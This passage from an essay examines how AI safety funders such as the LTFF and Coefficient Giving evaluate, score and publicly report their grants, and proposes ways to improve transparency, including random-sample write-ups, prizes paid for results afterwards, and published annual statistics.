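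Donors could follow individual grantmakers from one fund to another if funds kept separate records for each. The LTFF had the data for such records. One manager scored each application from −5 to +5, others could add their own scores, and the average had to exceed a threshold.

Splitting a fund's record by manager leaves less evidence about each person. If 30% of a fund's 60 grants succeed, the 95% interval for its success rate is about 18% to 42%. For a manager with the same success rate on 15 of those grants, the interval is about 7% to 53%. Managers may also handle different kinds of applications. The fairest comparison would use applications that two managers both scored but disagreed about, including any that another funder later supported.

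Giving What We Can considers it a positive signal that the old managers gave the new fund roughly $1 million that they could have distributed themselves. The signal is fairly weak because the manager announcing the closure also plans to advise the new fund and both funds have the same host, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

### Private reviews and public checks

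Coefficient Giving has examined some of its grantees in far more depth than ten researcher-days would allow. Ryan Kidd of MATS doubted that an independent team would do better, citing the funder's unpublished investigations of his programme. Internal reviewers can read confidential work, ask grantees awkward questions and consult technical colleagues. They also have good reason to get the answer right, because it affects how they spend the next grant.

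Nobody outside the grantmaker can check the result of an internal review. A renewed grant suggests that the review was favourable, but other donors can't tell whether the reviewers found large benefits or just no better use for the money. The reviewers may also be judging their own or their colleagues' decisions.

The public case for MATS illustrates the problem. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) presents the programme as a successful early bet. MATS grew from a student side project that received $250,000 in 2019 to a programme with around 100 fellows per cohort. But the main evidence of impact is MATS's own report that over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. The letter doesn't mention the internal investigations. It discloses that the chief executive's wife joined MATS in December 2025, which is another reason to want an outside check.

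The chief executive also admits to struggling for years to describe the organisation's track record crisply. A former Coefficient grantmaker wrote in 2026 that many of the most impressive successes were too sensitive to publish, and advised people considering the job to ask grantmakers for examples in person. That may help job candidates and large donors, but not small donors.

Funders have long argued that openness has drawbacks. Coefficient Giving's *Challenges of transparency* explains that anything the funder publishes can hurt its own reputation or upset the organisations it writes about. The amount of published explanation has fallen in recent years. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that the funder produced a short summary page for most grants until mid-2025. The funder still lists the vast majority of its grants in databases. Its technical AI safety giving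 rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, partly through a faster approval process.

Grilo (2024), in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants*, looked at the largest grant in each of the funder's 30 focus areas, most of them outside AI, and argued that the summary pages should be longer. The grants averaged $14.2 million, and 23 of the 30 pages explained the grant in a single paragraph.

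A commenter who had read some of the internal analyses thought they were pretty good, but predicted that if the funder released them, somebody would find real errors, others would call the work irresponsible, and staff would have to spend time replying even if the errors weren't worth fixing. Another commenter pointed to GiveWell, which publishes detailed spreadsheets, gets criticised for them, and is more trusted as a result. GiveWell's example is encouraging, but it mainly advises the public, while Coefficient mainly advises a few large donors, who can see everything anyway.

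Small funds have a better excuse for writing little about their grants. One of the LTFF's managers replied to Grilo that the fund made about 200 grants a year, that EA Funds, which ran it, had about two full-time staff, and that writing 500 to 1,000 pages a year about grants would have displaced more useful work. EA Funds had already stopped regularly publishing explanations of individual decisions because they took too long, according to *EA Funds has a public grants database*.

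Another commenter proposed a less laborious option, in which the grantmaker explains a random 10% of grants and draws the sample only after making the decisions. The two longest explanations in one LTFF report averaged 529 words. Twenty explanations of that length would total about 10,600 words, fewer than the report's 13,000. If a fifth of the fund's grants had poor reasoning behind them, a sample of 20 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of those grants.

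Grilo wanted larger grants to have a higher chance of selection because they account for most of the money. The commenter preferred a compromise, since grantmakers who knew which grants were likely to be picked might take less care over the others. A staff member at Manifund, which posts applications publicly, said that an application contains about 70% of what the grantmaker knows, and guessed that at least 80% of applications in this area could be public. Publishing applications takes the funder very little effort, but it shows only what the applicant argued, not why the funder agreed.

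### Should funders score applications?

In 2025 the head of a US advocacy group accused the main AI safety funders of using no formal criteria for most governance grants. He had previously refereed public funding for homelessness services, where a written rubric awarded points for each result. A rehousing programme could get up to 8 points for providing the apartments it had promised, for example, and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever couldn't be counted, and applicants could see the totals.

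AI safety funders had sent his group short rejections with no scores or benchmarks. He argued that, without written criteria, grantmakers drift towards projects they find appealing, such as research. He had a stake in this, since the funders had turned his group down and it had run out of money. But he sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders, and says none of their corrections changed his main point.

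In reply, one grantmaker worried that applicants would chase the targets, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. An LTFF manager said the fund deliberately included people with different principles, and doubted that any well-functioning fund had formal criteria. A third funder had once suggested comparing projects by how much each dollar reduced the risk of catastrophe, but now thought such estimates were too hard to get right. Coefficient does publish considerations for its AI governance grants, including theory of change, track record and cost-effectiveness, but it weighs them "holistically".

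Public funders routinely use formal criteria, so the claim that no good fund has them is wrong. But the homelessness rubric worked partly because everyone agreed that people should have somewhere to live and evaluators could count the beds. In AI safety, a precise score could give weight to things that don't matter, as MATS's coding test seems to have done.

In its defence, Longview also told Townsend that it made few enough grants to compare them directly, and that keeping a scoring system up to date would take time away from finding and assessing projects. This argument persuaded the evaluators, but it is weaker for a team that makes 200 grants a year.

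A funder could get most of the benefit by scoring each application on four or five criteria and letting grantmakers overrule the total if they explain why. The critic himself wanted grantmakers to be free to overrule the scores. After a few years, the funder could check which criteria had predicted success and whether the overruled cases did better or worse than expected from their scores.

### Who pays the evaluator

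A grantee that commissions a study of itself usually chooses the evaluator, supplies the data and decides whether to publish. AI Safety Camp's assessment by Arb Research had some of these problems, and Arb's directors also had personal connections to the camp. One of the camp's organisers later agreed that readers should treat the report with some skepticism, but said the organisers had stressed from the start that they wanted neutral research. The report's modest estimate of how many participants the camp turned into researchers suggests that Arb wasn't simply trying to please its client.

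Selective publication is harder to detect than a biased author. Suppose half of all commissioned studies are favourable, and organisations publish all of those but only 30% of the rest. Then 77% of published studies will be favourable, even if every evaluator is honest. The evaluations that the LTFF commissioned and found disappointing may have been poor work, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing them.

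A donor can avoid much of this by hiring the evaluator directly and announcing the study before it starts, with a promise to publish the main results whatever they are. The evaluator should receive full payment before anyone knows the results. A donor who has already given millions to the programme isn't neutral either, so several donors with different views could share the cost.

Complete independence is probably impossible in such a small field. When the LTFF decided to distribute much of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, Lightcone, whose founder was also an LTFF manager, waived its fees on that money to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A reader approved but pointed out that the more important conflict was that people would be allocating money to friends and former colleagues. An evaluator from another field would have fewer friends to protect. They could check whether grantmakers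 had declared their ties and stayed out of decisions involving them, while safety researchers judged the technical work.

### Paying for results afterwards

**Retroactive funding** pays people for useful work they have already done. A funder might announce in 2027 that it will award prizes in 2029 for the safety research that turned out to be most useful. Researchers without savings could sell a share of any future prize to an investor who pays their living costs now.

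The prizes would have to be large. If a $40,000 stipend has a 10% chance of producing prize-winning work, an investor needs a prize of at least $400,000 to break even. A prize of that size for six months of research costs the same as ten ordinary stipends, but the investor pays for the failures and so has a strong reason to choose well.

Prizes also create a budget for evaluation. The funder could spend 5% of a $400,000 prize, or $20,000, on checking who used the work and what they would have done without it.

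Prizes can reward reckless projects that happened to turn out well. Suppose a project has an equal chance of doing 100 units of good or 150 units of harm. On average it does 25 units of harm, but an investor who shares in the prize and pays nothing for the damage might still want to fund it. The judges should therefore refuse to pay for projects that were a bad bet at the start, so they still have to assess the original decision. Like any other evaluator, they also have difficulty seeing whether research reduced the risk of catastrophe. And if investors doubt that the prize money will be there in two years, they won't pay anyone's living costs.

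Funders could pay for evaluation itself in this way. For many years one volunteer wrote a long annual comparison of AI alignment organisations, most recently for 2021. The volunteer eventually found the work painful and couldn't tell how many people it helped. Some donors did say, sometimes years later, that they had benefited. Someone at Manifund then offered to consider a retroactive payment, or to commission new editions.

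Lightcone Commons normally charges funders a 2% evaluator fee, which would raise $300,000–500,000 on its planned first round of $15–25 million if every funder paid it. A platform like this could hold back part of its evaluators' pay for two years, then give more to those whose recommendations and warnings had held up best.

### What a funder could publish

*End of year fund updates are great*, a donor's appeal for more reporting, estimates that a fund could contract out a basic annual update in 40 hours or less. A fuller report would take longer. None of the following requires a funder to identify a grantee who wants privacy, but the funder should merge any category with only a handful of grants so that readers can't work out who is in it.

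- The number of applications, approvals and rejections for each kind of grant, with the amounts and the share that went to anonymous grantees.
- The criteria, the range of scores and the funding bar, including any changes during the year.
- The number of forecasts that came due, how accurate they were, and how many nobody scored.
- The number of past grants that met, exceeded or missed expectations, with the rules for deciding and a separate count of unknowns.
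- Explanations for a random sample of grants, with names and identifying details removed unless the grantee agrees to publication.
- How often grantmakers consulted outside experts, and how often they overruled them.
- The number and value of grants where a decision-maker had a personal or financial tie to the grantee, and how often that person stepped aside.
- Which grantmakers were responsible for each year's decisions, and which of them still work there.
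- A list of internal reviews, with their dates and methods, who carried them out, and whether they changed any funding decisions.
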